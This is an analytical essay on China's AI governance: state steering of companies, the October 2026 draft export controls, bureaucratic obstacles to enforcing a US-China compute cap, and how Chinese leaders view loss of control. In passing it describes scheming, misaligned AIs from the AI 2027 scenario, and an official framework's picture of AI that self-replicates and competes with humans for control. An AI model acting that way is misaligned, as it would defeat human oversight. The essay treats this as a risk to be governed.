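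None of this proves that officials leave chips to the market. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for China. During such a shortage, a ministry could ration chips by telling Huawei which customers to serve first, and outsiders might not notice straight away. They probably would notice an 80 per cent diversion, because most other developers would run short of chips and stop releasing new models. But Moonshot and Alibaba have both since produced models with more than two trillion parameters.

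### How the state steers separate companies

Beijing has many ways of directing these companies without merging them, starting with telling them what it wants. The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, says China should "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Earlier official uses of the Chinese term could be read as "general-purpose AI", but Qian points out that the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. Even so, AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested in AGI but hasn't organised its policy around it.

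The government puts more weight on "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. This would use many of China's scarce chips for factory software and chatbots, which a government that cared only about winning a race to superintelligence would be unlikely to want.

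But Qian found that state-backed laboratories also cite the AI Plus programme to justify work aimed at AGI. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, for example, describes a system that feeds records of its own work back into training and that found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. The institute presents this as a contribution to the adoption targets. MiniMax, which Chinese rivals regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Both look like early steps towards the automated research central to *AI 2027*, and neither needed a national project. The lack of a merger is therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies are not making progress.

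The state also influences AI companies through funding. A state chip fund set up in 2024 has about $47.5 billion, and a separate national AI fund followed in 2025 with 60 billion yuan (just over $8 billion). City governments invest too, often in companies that compete with one another. The Party also has a presence inside private companies, since its constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work. State investors hold small stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. These stakes carry special rights, which in ByteDance's case include a board seat.

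Officials have also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. In 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and then barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented.

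The state has also become stricter about people and companies leaving. In 2025, authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travel to the United States. The government went much further with Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent. Rong (荣, 2026) describes the case in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries had opened an investigation. In April 2026 the government ordered the parties to cancel the sale, and in August Manus said it was independent again. New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July, while the case was still open.

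### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that public consultation ran until 15 November and that exporters must register certain transfers in advance until final rules are issued.

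The draft would ban exports of a few technologies outright, including tools that let AI generate and mutate malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work. Most of the commercially important models would fall into the restricted group, which companies may export with a licence. Rong lists three tests for it, and a model needs to meet only one:

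- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The three Chinese models that pass the size test are Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small to pass but qualifies by its ranking.

The draft changes little for most of these models because it exempts technology already in the public domain. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it isn't exempt. Foreign customers may keep using restricted models through apps, websites and APIs. The draft applies when a company transfers the technology itself, for instance by installing a restricted model on servers abroad.

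Future open releases would get automatic licences. In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson promises that companies could export almost as soon as they file. The spokesperson also says the ministries consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. This is more how a government treats an industry it regulates than one it is about to absorb. A week later, *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

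Beijing considered going further. Over the summer, it met leading companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones, according to three people quoted in AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Trivium China, a research firm, named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu as participants and saw Beijing balancing competitiveness and security. That summer, Xi also told a conference in Shanghai that China would help other countries develop AI and promote its open-source models, according to Tan's *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026). The October draft mostly favors openness, but The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing was also making clear that it could cut off access to the models if it chose.

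These controls stop technology from leaving China. They do not require Chinese companies to share their methods with each other, or limit how capable a model may become or how much compute a company may use to train it. They do introduce a threshold based on training compute, and officials will need figures from the companies to apply it. Officials would need the same figures to enforce a cap on computing power, but the draft requires them only when someone wants to export.

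### Could a merger still be coming?

There is a serious case for *AI 2027*'s prediction of a merger, even though its date looks wrong. China has concentrated its scientists on one goal before. While much poorer than the United States, it tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970, using secret sites and researchers reassigned from other work. The Party still talks about a "new whole-nation system" for critical technologies, and since 2020 it has shown that it can make even its richest technology companies obey within months. A leader who became convinced that AGI would decide the country's future might use the bomb programme as a model. The controls of 2026 would then look like preparation, since a government that wants to pool its companies' secrets first has to stop those secrets from leaving the country.

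But the bomb programme had advantages that an AI merger would lack. The state already employed the scientists and owned the factories, and the programme had no commercial customers. Today's AI developers have shareholders and products that hundreds of millions of people use. A merger would also disrupt the AI Plus programme, which depends on companies competing to sell AI cheaply. If Beijing wanted concentration, it would more likely give one or two companies preferential access to chips and contracts and let the others continue, which is closer to what it has done with Huawei in semiconductors.

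If a merger had begun, the leading companies might all stop releasing their best models within a few months. Well-known researchers might leave competing companies for the same institute and stop publishing. Huawei's customers might report that deliveries had ended while the cooling plant at one site grew far larger than any at Horinger. So far, only the summer talks about unreleased models come close to any of these signs, and those talks ended in a draft that makes open releases easier than other exports.

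### What this means for a deal

Beijing can bind many companies at once. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration issued rules for chatbots that imitate people and form emotional ties with users. Before the rules took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would switch off the custom agents in their apps, and Tencent had already removed a similar feature, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). ByteDance was willing to cut users off from their data to comply. The rules governed how AI is used, and officials could check compliance by opening the app.

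They couldn't check a cap on capability or compute that way, because the models that matter most under such a cap are unreleased and training happens in data centres that users never see. In *AI 2027*, one order to DeepCent would stop China's project, and inspectors would know to start at Tianwan. In the real China, inspectors would have to cover at least eight developers, other companies with large clusters, and hundreds of data centres. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, could reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues in about a day, if the 50,000 chips in its reported cluster are about as fast as 910Cs and run at a third of their peak speed.

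A crowded industry does give inspectors one advantage, because more information gets out. Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts for their shareholders, researchers change employers, and outsiders can test any open-weight model. Outsiders would learn much less about a guarded site whose staff rarely leave, and a foreign government would have more reason to suspect that the best work was happening elsewhere. So Washington might find a single project harder to trust, even though Beijing would find it easier to control. All this weakens *AI 2040* less than *AI 2027*, because the plan in *AI 2040* doesn't depend on a merger.

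Neither kind of inspection would solve the problem of openly released models. Once people have downloaded a model, no government can recall it, and anyone with enough chips can keep improving it. A limit on capability would therefore need a rule about which models companies may publish. Chinese companies would lose more from such a rule than their American rivals, because they have won so many users abroad by releasing free models.

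## Would one leader decide, or a bureaucracy?

Xi Jinping would almost certainly decide whether to sign an agreement with the United States on AI limits. But ministries, standards committees and provincial governments would decide much of what the agreement meant in practice inside China, and some would have good reasons to weaken it. Most of the scenarios leave out the role of these bodies.

In *AI 2027*, hawks and doves advise the General Secretary and he commits the country, but nobody in either camp has a name, a ministry or a budget. The story describes American institutions in more detail. A staffer writes the President a memo of options, advisers from the technology industry talk him out of nationalising OpenBrain, and Congress issues subpoenas. In the race ending, a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using an AI that may be dangerous, and no Chinese decision in the story is that close.

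Scenario writers have practical reasons to portray one leader deciding for China. They know Washington better, Chinese elite politics is secretive, and a long plot is easier to write with a single decision-maker in Beijing. A single decision-maker also lets analysts treat the US and China as players in a game, as *Agreements Have a Clock* does. But this approach leaves out the officials who tell the leader what AI can do, and those who would have to enforce a limit that hurts their own programmes.

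### Two models of how governments choose

Political scientists have argued for decades about the unitary model, which treats a state as one person who has a set of goals, weighs the advantages and disadvantages of each option, and picks the best. The classic treatment is Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Under the unitary model, China would accept a cap on AI if it gained more from restraining America than it lost by restraining itself. To predict its answer, an analyst needs to know the compute gap, the size of the danger and the quality of verification, which most of the scenarios discuss.

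Allison offered two alternative explanations. The first is that governments act through organisations that follow routines. Moscow wanted its missiles in Cuba kept secret, but Soviet crews laid out the sites as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. The second is that policy results from bargaining among officials whose positions shape how they see a problem, so a government can end up with a policy none of them would have chosen. Later writers often combine the two as the bureaucratic model. To predict China's answer with this model, an analyst has to know who drafts the text and whose consent the drafter needs.

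Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg applied this kind of thinking to China in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of large energy projects, and the approach became known as "fragmented authoritarianism". Below the top, many bodies share authority, and those of equal rank can't give each other binding orders. A ministry has the same rank as a province, so a minister can't instruct a governor. The two have to bargain, or take the dispute to someone senior enough to settle it. The Three Gorges dam spent decades in such disputes, partly because people upstream would lose their homes while people downstream gained protection from floods.

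### How much has Xi changed?

One objection is that this describes the China of the 1980s. Xi has since gathered far more power for himself. China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and in 2022 he began a third term as Party leader with a Standing Committee of allies. He has also moved decisions from the State Council to Party commissions.

Xi sometimes gets involved in the details of policy. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives several examples. Xi commented on a ministry's plans to crack down on private tutoring, and he cancelled the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised the government. He also tied himself to the "zero COVID" policy, which locked down major cities for months.

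But Sheehan found little sign that Xi shaped the AI rules. State media didn't describe him as directing them, and the rules lacked the uncompromising style of policies he runs personally. In a 2018 speech he called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and left officials to work out what that meant. Many provisions came from scholars and think tanks. Tencent got the alarming word "deepfakes" replaced with "deep synthesis", which became the official term.

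That was in 2023, and Xi has since taken a more visible interest. In 2025 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, presented his ministry's AI plans as a response to Xi's "important instructions", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*. This is good evidence that ministries compete to show loyalty on AI, but weaker evidence that Xi chooses among their plans.

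More recently, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a paper on US-China AI talks, calls China's system for governing AI "fragmented by design". Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders rather than putting one in charge, and their agencies check one another. If this is right, strong central power and a divided bureaucracy go together, because a leader who wants no subordinate to control AI policy will keep several competing over it.

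The single-leader model better describes the decision itself, while the bureaucratic model explains more about what Xi hears before he decides and what happens to his decision afterwards. A cap negotiated with an American president is the sort of decision Xi would make himself, and no ministry would openly oppose him once he had made it. He is also the only person who commands both the civilian ministries and the army.

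### Who would gain or lose from a limit

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, maps the Chinese agencies that work on AI but warns that outsiders have only a limited view of their rivalries. The table below combines his map with the Asia Society's. Its last column is inferred from each body's duties and programmes.

| Body | Main role in AI | Route to the top | Probable attitude to limits |
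|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Speaks for China abroad | The Party's foreign affairs commission | Likes broad principles agreed through the UN |
| Commerce ministry | Runs export controls and trade talks | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Treats limits as one item in a trade bargain |
| Cyberspace Administration | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff | Could support limits that it polices itself |
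| Industry ministry | Promotes industrial AI and sets technical standards | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Accepts testing standards, resists caps on compute |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency | Coordinates AI policy and plans computing networks | Vice Premiers Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng | Resists caps that would leave data centres idle |
| Science ministry, which is also the office of the Party's science commission | Advises on long-term trends and funds national projects | Ding Xuexiang | Might warn of danger, but would protect research |
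| Ministry of State Security | Gathers foreign intelligence and tests AI for cyber weaknesses | The Party's national security commission | Wants to see into American labs and keep foreigners out of Chinese ones |
| The army | Develops military AI | The military commission, which Xi chairs | Wants an exemption |

The officials who talk to foreigners about AI often have little power over it at home. In September 2026 the foreign ministry called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and said it was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The ministry would give up nothing under either position, since it has no data centres to close. The Asia Society judges that it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that have them.

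It may also be losing control of the talks. One of its departments led the Chinese side at the previous AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024. The first dialogue with the Trump administration was part of the trade negotiations, according to a commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Commerce officials have more direct power, because they can offer or withhold exports, but the planning commission can overrule them in sensitive cases.

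A cap on computing power would hurt stronger bodies. The planning commission built its role in AI on computing networks and now leads the AI Plus programme. In June 2026 the industry ministry published 17 tasks for AI and communications, and its goals for 2030 include more computing infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines* (2026). Centrally owned state companies have a stake too, because their supervisor, Zhang Yuzhuo, told them in February to become key providers of computing infrastructure, as China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reported. Officials who have promised more data centres would have to explain to their superiors why they were building fewer.

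The same officials might accept a cap on capability, or on the size of a single training run. Data centres could keep running existing models for factories and public services, which is what AI Plus mostly needs. The companies training the largest models would still object, but they would have fewer allies in government.

The Cyberspace Administration might even gain from a cap. It already makes developers register models and test them before release, and in the past two years its technical bodies have looked beyond censorship to AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control. Enforcing a cap would give the agency power over companies' research as well as their products. It also has close access to Xi through Cai Qi, and the Asia Society expects the agency's warnings about AI to reach the leadership quickly. But unlike the researchers who alarm the General Secretary in *AI 2027*, the agency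 might also be asking for more power.

The army reports through a separate channel. Since 2018, its science and technology commission has run "rapid response groups" in cities such as Xi'an and Shenzhen to look for commercial breakthroughs with military uses. A rule from a civilian regulator wouldn't bind the army unless Xi gave a separate order.

No Chinese agency has both the skill to test the most advanced models and the authority to stop them. In 2024 Chinese experts who worried about safety pushed for a national AI safety institute, partly so that China could join an international network of such institutes. Sheehan heard that several parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The government eventually settled on an association of existing institutions, which opened in February 2025. Some of its members test models, but the association itself doesn't. The Asia Society finds a similar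 gap in Washington, where the agency that knows most about testing can't block a release.

The lead agency can also change. The science ministry coordinated AI policy after 2017, when the Cyberspace Administration was marginal, according to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration then wrote the first binding rules, and after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership reportedly asked the planning commission to coordinate. The agency that negotiates a ten-year agreement could therefore lose its influence before the agreement ends.

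### From a handshake to a data centre

Suppose that Xi and an American president agree to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in both countries, the threshold in China's draft export controls. So far, the two governments have agreed to much less. In September, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff that channel.

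To negotiate a limit, officials first have to define a training run. Developers train a model in stages, often using data that another model has generated. If trade negotiators agreed to count only the first stage, companies could move much of the work into later ones. China's army might not take part in the talks but could still get a sentence added exempting military systems, and the Pentagon would probably want the same.

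Once the Party leadership approves the text of the cap, it has to choose an agency to enforce it. The Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and the science ministry all have a claim, and each has a senior patron. Their dispute could delay the cap for months, or it could end like the one over the safety institute, with a body that includes all the contenders but has no power to give orders.

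The chosen agency then drafts a regulation. In Sheehan's account of earlier AI rules, the Cyberspace Administration does this, often with help from experts attached to other ministries, and then asks those ministries to sign the draft. Their signatures make a rule easier to enforce, but each signatory can ask for changes. Agencies still work this way. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration issued a policy framework for AI agents jointly with the planning commission and the industry ministry. Trivium China describes the framework as a familiar mix of faster development and tighter security.

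A draft can change a lot at this stage. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring chatbots' training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. Companies and scholars objected, and the final version, published three months later, was much looser. It also exempted models that companies hadn't offered to the public, and a cap on training would have to cover those.

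After the two presidents announce a number, a standards committee decides how to count FLOP. It could require records from the chips themselves or accept the total each company reports. Few people outside the industry would notice this choice, but it could matter more than the number itself.

**Enforcement in a province.** In Inner Mongolia, for example, where Huawei has its Horinger campus, the regional cyberspace office follows guidance from Beijing but also answers to the regional Party committee, which wants the investment and influences the office's budget and promotions. Local governments compete hard for AI companies. In December 2025, Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, opened its own AI development bureau to attract leading firms (Xinhua, 2025).

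If Horinger's chips ran at a third of their peak speed, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks, so an inspector who visited every three months could miss a whole run. A company could also stop at 6 × 10²⁵, file its report, and begin a second run of the same size from the finished model. The two runs together would exceed the limit by a fifth, even though each was under it.

If the cap had an 85 per cent chance of getting through each of these five stages intact, it would have only about a 44 per cent chance of surviving all five. This assumes the stages are independent, and in China they may not be. The cap's chances would be better at every stage if Xi kept asking about it than if he lost interest.

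### Why an independent regulator wouldn't solve this

Some treaty proposals would take enforcement away from politicians to avoid these problems. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. National regulators would license large training runs and could stop a run, revoke a company's licence or dissolve the company. The plan calls for these regulators to be largely independent of political decisions.

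The Chinese Communist Party doesn't allow rival centres of power, so no agency could close a leading AI company against the leadership's wishes. A forecast that gives an agency this power is wrong about how a one-party state works. When Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's listing in 2020, they were carrying out a decision from above. An AI regulator could likewise be overruled if the leadership decided that one large training run was worth an exception.

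Local officials could also defeat the plan. After China began a national campaign for cleaner air in 2013, governments in industrial provinces such as Hebei under-reported emissions. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to improve the readings. Compliance improved after Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed local governments. AI companies could similarly hide training by splitting up runs or using undeclared chips. *A Narrow Path* relies partly on internal oversight committees, which tend to be weak in Chinese firms.

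A version designed for China would rely on rank and technical skill rather than independence. An inspectorate could report straight to a Party commission, employ its own engineers and use the existing Party committees inside companies. China's civil nuclear industry offers a partial precedent, since its regulators answer to the Party but have a good reputation for competence. Such an inspectorate could stop a company or a province from cheating, but Washington would still need its own means of checking because the inspectorate couldn't stop the leadership from changing its mind.

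Pressure from the top can also make officials enforce a rule too hard. In 2021 several provinces fell behind on their annual targets for energy use, and in September they cut power to factories to catch up. If a compute cap were divided among provinces, officials could neglect it for months and then order everything switched off. American analysts who think of China as a single decision-maker might mistake this neglect for a secret decision by Xi to cheat, and give up on an agreement he was still trying to enforce.

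## Do China's leaders fear losing control of AI?

Xi Jinping has publicly named loss of control as a danger of AI, but in his published speeches he doesn't treat it as a reason to slow AI down. Most of the scenarios depend on a stronger fear than those speeches express. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the General Secretary offers large concessions after Chinese researchers show him that advanced systems may be misaligned. In *AI 2040*, China's leaders already worry about a catastrophe before the Americans make their offer.

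Chinese officials have at least four different worries about AI:

- people could use it to spread information the Party can't control, or lose their jobs to it and protest;
- China could fall behind the United States;
- criminals or terrorists could use it to break into networks or build weapons;
- AI could escape human control.

Each worry leads to a different policy. If Beijing worries about what chatbots say, it can censor them without other countries' help. If it fears falling behind, it will want more chips and faster progress, even if it might accept other terms in a bargain. Fear that terrorists will use AI is a reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of models and perhaps to share warnings with other countries. Only the fear of losing control of AI would give China a reason to hold back its own best systems even if it were ahead.

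### What "control" means in Chinese documents

Chinese officials use the word *kekong* ("controllable") in more than one sense. Xi used two of them in one speech to the Politburo in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He called for "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, meaning technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off. He also told officials to ensure that AI itself is controllable. An English reader who searches official texts for "controllable AI" will therefore find many passages about chips.

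Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control" (*shikong*), according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. CISS proposes a definition that covers both systems that stop following rules or human intentions and systems that people can no longer manage. Under that definition, a chatbot that starts criticising the Party is out of control even if its maker could switch it off in seconds.

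The Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published yet another interpretation of the idea in July 2026. In *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), a commentator using the pen name Wen Ping worries that people will hand their judgement to algorithms and become "data nodes". Wen Ping cites Marx to argue that AI is an extension of the human intellect and must stay a tool. People can misuse a tool or rely on it too much, but a tool has no aims of its own, so this view is hard to reconcile with the scheming AIs in *AI 2027*.

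### The official record since 2025

Six official texts and speeches provide most of the evidence, and they carry very different weight.

| Text | Who issued it | Weight | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi, speaking to the Party leadership | Sets the direction for every ministry | A general clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law, which tells the state to monitor risks but sets no limits |
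| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | The Chinese government, at its yearly AI conference | A proposal to other countries | A treaty founding a new international AI organisation |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Two technical bodies under the Cyberspace Administration | Voluntary guidance | Work on a standard for grading AI risks |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | The national legislature, following the Party's proposals | Guides officials and spending | Programmes and targets, with no cap on developers |
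| Legislative plan, May 2026 | The State Council | Tells ministries what to draft | No national AI law by early November 2026 |
| World AI Conference speech, July 2026 | Xi | The leader's public position | More promises of an AI law |

At the April 2025 session Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and he asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found this much more specific than earlier policy statements, including those from the Politburo's only previous session on AI, in 2018. But Xi didn't say which risks he meant, at least in the published summary, and he spent far more of the speech on catching up. He told the Politburo to face China's weaknesses, master high-end chips and "win superiority" in AI. Xi may have said more in the room, since Xinhua's summary is the fullest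 public account, as DigiChina's *Forum* on the session points out. (DigiChina is a Stanford project that analyses Chinese technology policy.)

Three months later Premier Li Qiang presented the action plan in Shanghai. The full text, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins with the opportunities AI brings and calls the technology an international public good. Only one of its thirteen points is mainly about safety. Others cover infrastructure, data, energy, technical standards and help for poorer countries. At the same conference Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China's legislature ratified its founding agreement on 6 November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Ratification is a binding step, but joining an organisation is much easier than accepting a limit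 on AI.

Framework 2.0 contains the most explicit passages on loss of control. It describes a future AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control, and the 2024 version had a similar passage. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the framework calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to build "circuit breakers" and a one-click control for extreme situations. On misuse, the framework warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and it calls for developers to remove such material from training data.

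Chinese officials may have meant the framework partly for foreigners. It came with an official English translation, and an expert quoted by China Daily presented it as a way to align China with international norms. But Sheehan and Singer think its main audience was domestic. The Cyberspace Administration released it during China's own cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and the 2024 version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. The framework is therefore good evidence that Chinese experts and at least one powerful regulator take loss of control seriously. It is weaker evidence of the Party leaders' priorities, because it covers nearly thirty risks and doesn't show which ones they care about most.

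In the Five-Year Plan, Beijing chose a method of regulation poorly suited to the danger of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan describes "trigger-based regulation", under which officials let a technology develop and step in quickly when a concrete risk appears. This could work well for delivery drones or deepfakes, but if an AI system escaped control, the event that triggered regulation might also make it impossible.

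Xi went further in his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, saying that AI must always be "under human control" and that governments should keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026). In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She also notes that he distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, which might mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. But she doubts that the speech shows concern about misalignment in the sense Western safety researchers use. Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions, and wanted AI to advance "with both speed and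 stability".

A planned AI law might turn these statements into duties. The State Council promised a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but dropped it from the 2025 plan. In May 2026 it said it would speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, National Law Review reported. The Party's Central Committee approved the plan, according to techieray's *Ctrl+AI+Reg* (2026), so the promise has backing above the ministries. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists data, computing power and algorithms among the related subjects for new rules. On 3 November an official at the planning commission repeated the promise to speed up the law and added that safety standards would cover AI's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the promise, noted that China still had no national law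 devoted to AI.

A "whole life cycle" should include training. The law will reach the systems that matter most for loss of control if it lets regulators inspect a model during training or stop a company from using it internally. If it covers only products offered to the public, it will mostly extend China's existing rules.

### Does the leadership take AGI seriously?

People who expect AI to become much more capable than humans are the most afraid of losing control of it. Observers disagree about whether China's leaders expect this, and for several years most Western specialists on China thought they didn't.

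Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI at all. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and the government's main programme was AI Plus. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the programme's founding document, sets the aim of "revolutionary leaps for productive forces", Marxist language for economic growth. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, similarly says that China uses AI on practical problems while America pursues AGI to answer philosophical questions.

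Xi's comparisons fit this view. In January 2026 he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and likened it to the industrial revolution, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*. In Shanghai he compared it with steam engines, electricity and the internet, which changed the world but gave no one reason to worry that they would resist being turned off.

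The evidence on the other side has grown since 2025. The new Five-Year Plan mentions AGI as something to explore, and Qian traces how the idea reached the leadership from below. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, thinks an AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust when they change. A few months later he described AI systems that would break a goal into tasks, act, and use the results to improve their own behaviour. Xinhua's summary of the Politburo session doesn't mention AGI, so outsiders don't know whether he shared these ideas with the leaders.

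Many Chinese scientists also expect AGI to arrive by a different route. American companies mostly hope to reach it by automating programming and research. In the Chinese alternative Qian describes, developers first build a model that understands images and sound as well as text and can predict how its surroundings will respond to an action. They then put the model into a robot, which acts in the real world, and the results become training data for the next version. Robots take time to build and to collect experience, so this loop would run much more slowly than one that used only software.

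Qian suspects the chip shortage helps explain why the idea is popular. A company without enough compute has an incentive to believe in a path to AGI on which compute matters less and China's factories matter more. If Qian is right, Chinese thinking could change once better chips arrive.

Beijing's interest in limits depends on how its leaders expect AGI to arrive at least as much as on whether they use the term. Leaders who expect slow progress through robots and factories can reasonably plan to fix problems as they appear, but those who expect software to improve itself within months have a reason to want limits in advance. Chinese companies are also automating their own coding, usually without calling it a step towards AGI, so China's leaders could be slow to notice if AI at home began improving itself quickly.

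*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that, even after the rapid progress of 2026, China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That is reassuring for anyone who fears a race, but it fits poorly with scenarios in which China negotiates because it sees what superintelligence could do. If the reason is that Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence soon, it also has less reason to accept limits as protection against it.

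### Telling a belief from a diplomatic line

China benefits from talking about AI safety whether or not its leaders are afraid. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argues in the DigiChina forum on the 2026 conference that Chinese officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while China's models lagged. Now that those models are close to the best in the world, Lu argues, a country that wants to lead on AI has to show that it shares other governments' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Better models would also give Beijing better reasons to be afraid, so its speeches about safety could reflect either fear or self-interest.

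To judge whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI, it helps to look at what the government funds, what it punishes and what the Party tells its own officials, because statements that leaders can make without risk or sacrifice can't settle the question.

In July 2026 a spokesman for China's planning commission cited an estimate that the country's computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan (about $550 billion) in new direct investment by 2030. He also said that China's AI computing capacity was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier. *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports that at the same briefing he promised to speed up AI legislation and said that humans must lead AI's development. Beijing has published no figure of similar size for preventing loss of control. These numbers show how much it fears falling behind. They don't rule out other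 fears, since American companies spend even more on compute and some of their leaders say openly that AI might kill everyone.

In enforcing AI rules, China's regulators have been strictest about information. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public, it has to test the model against a national standard that lists 31 risks, beginning with content that offends "core socialist values". The list also covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights, but not a model that escapes its developer's control. Sheehan and Singer likewise found that control of politically sensitive content had driven China's binding AI rules up to 2025, and they did not expect that to change. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have stopped a training run because the model might become uncontrollable. The October 2026 draft export controls would, however, address some misuse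 by banning the export of certain tools for making malicious code.

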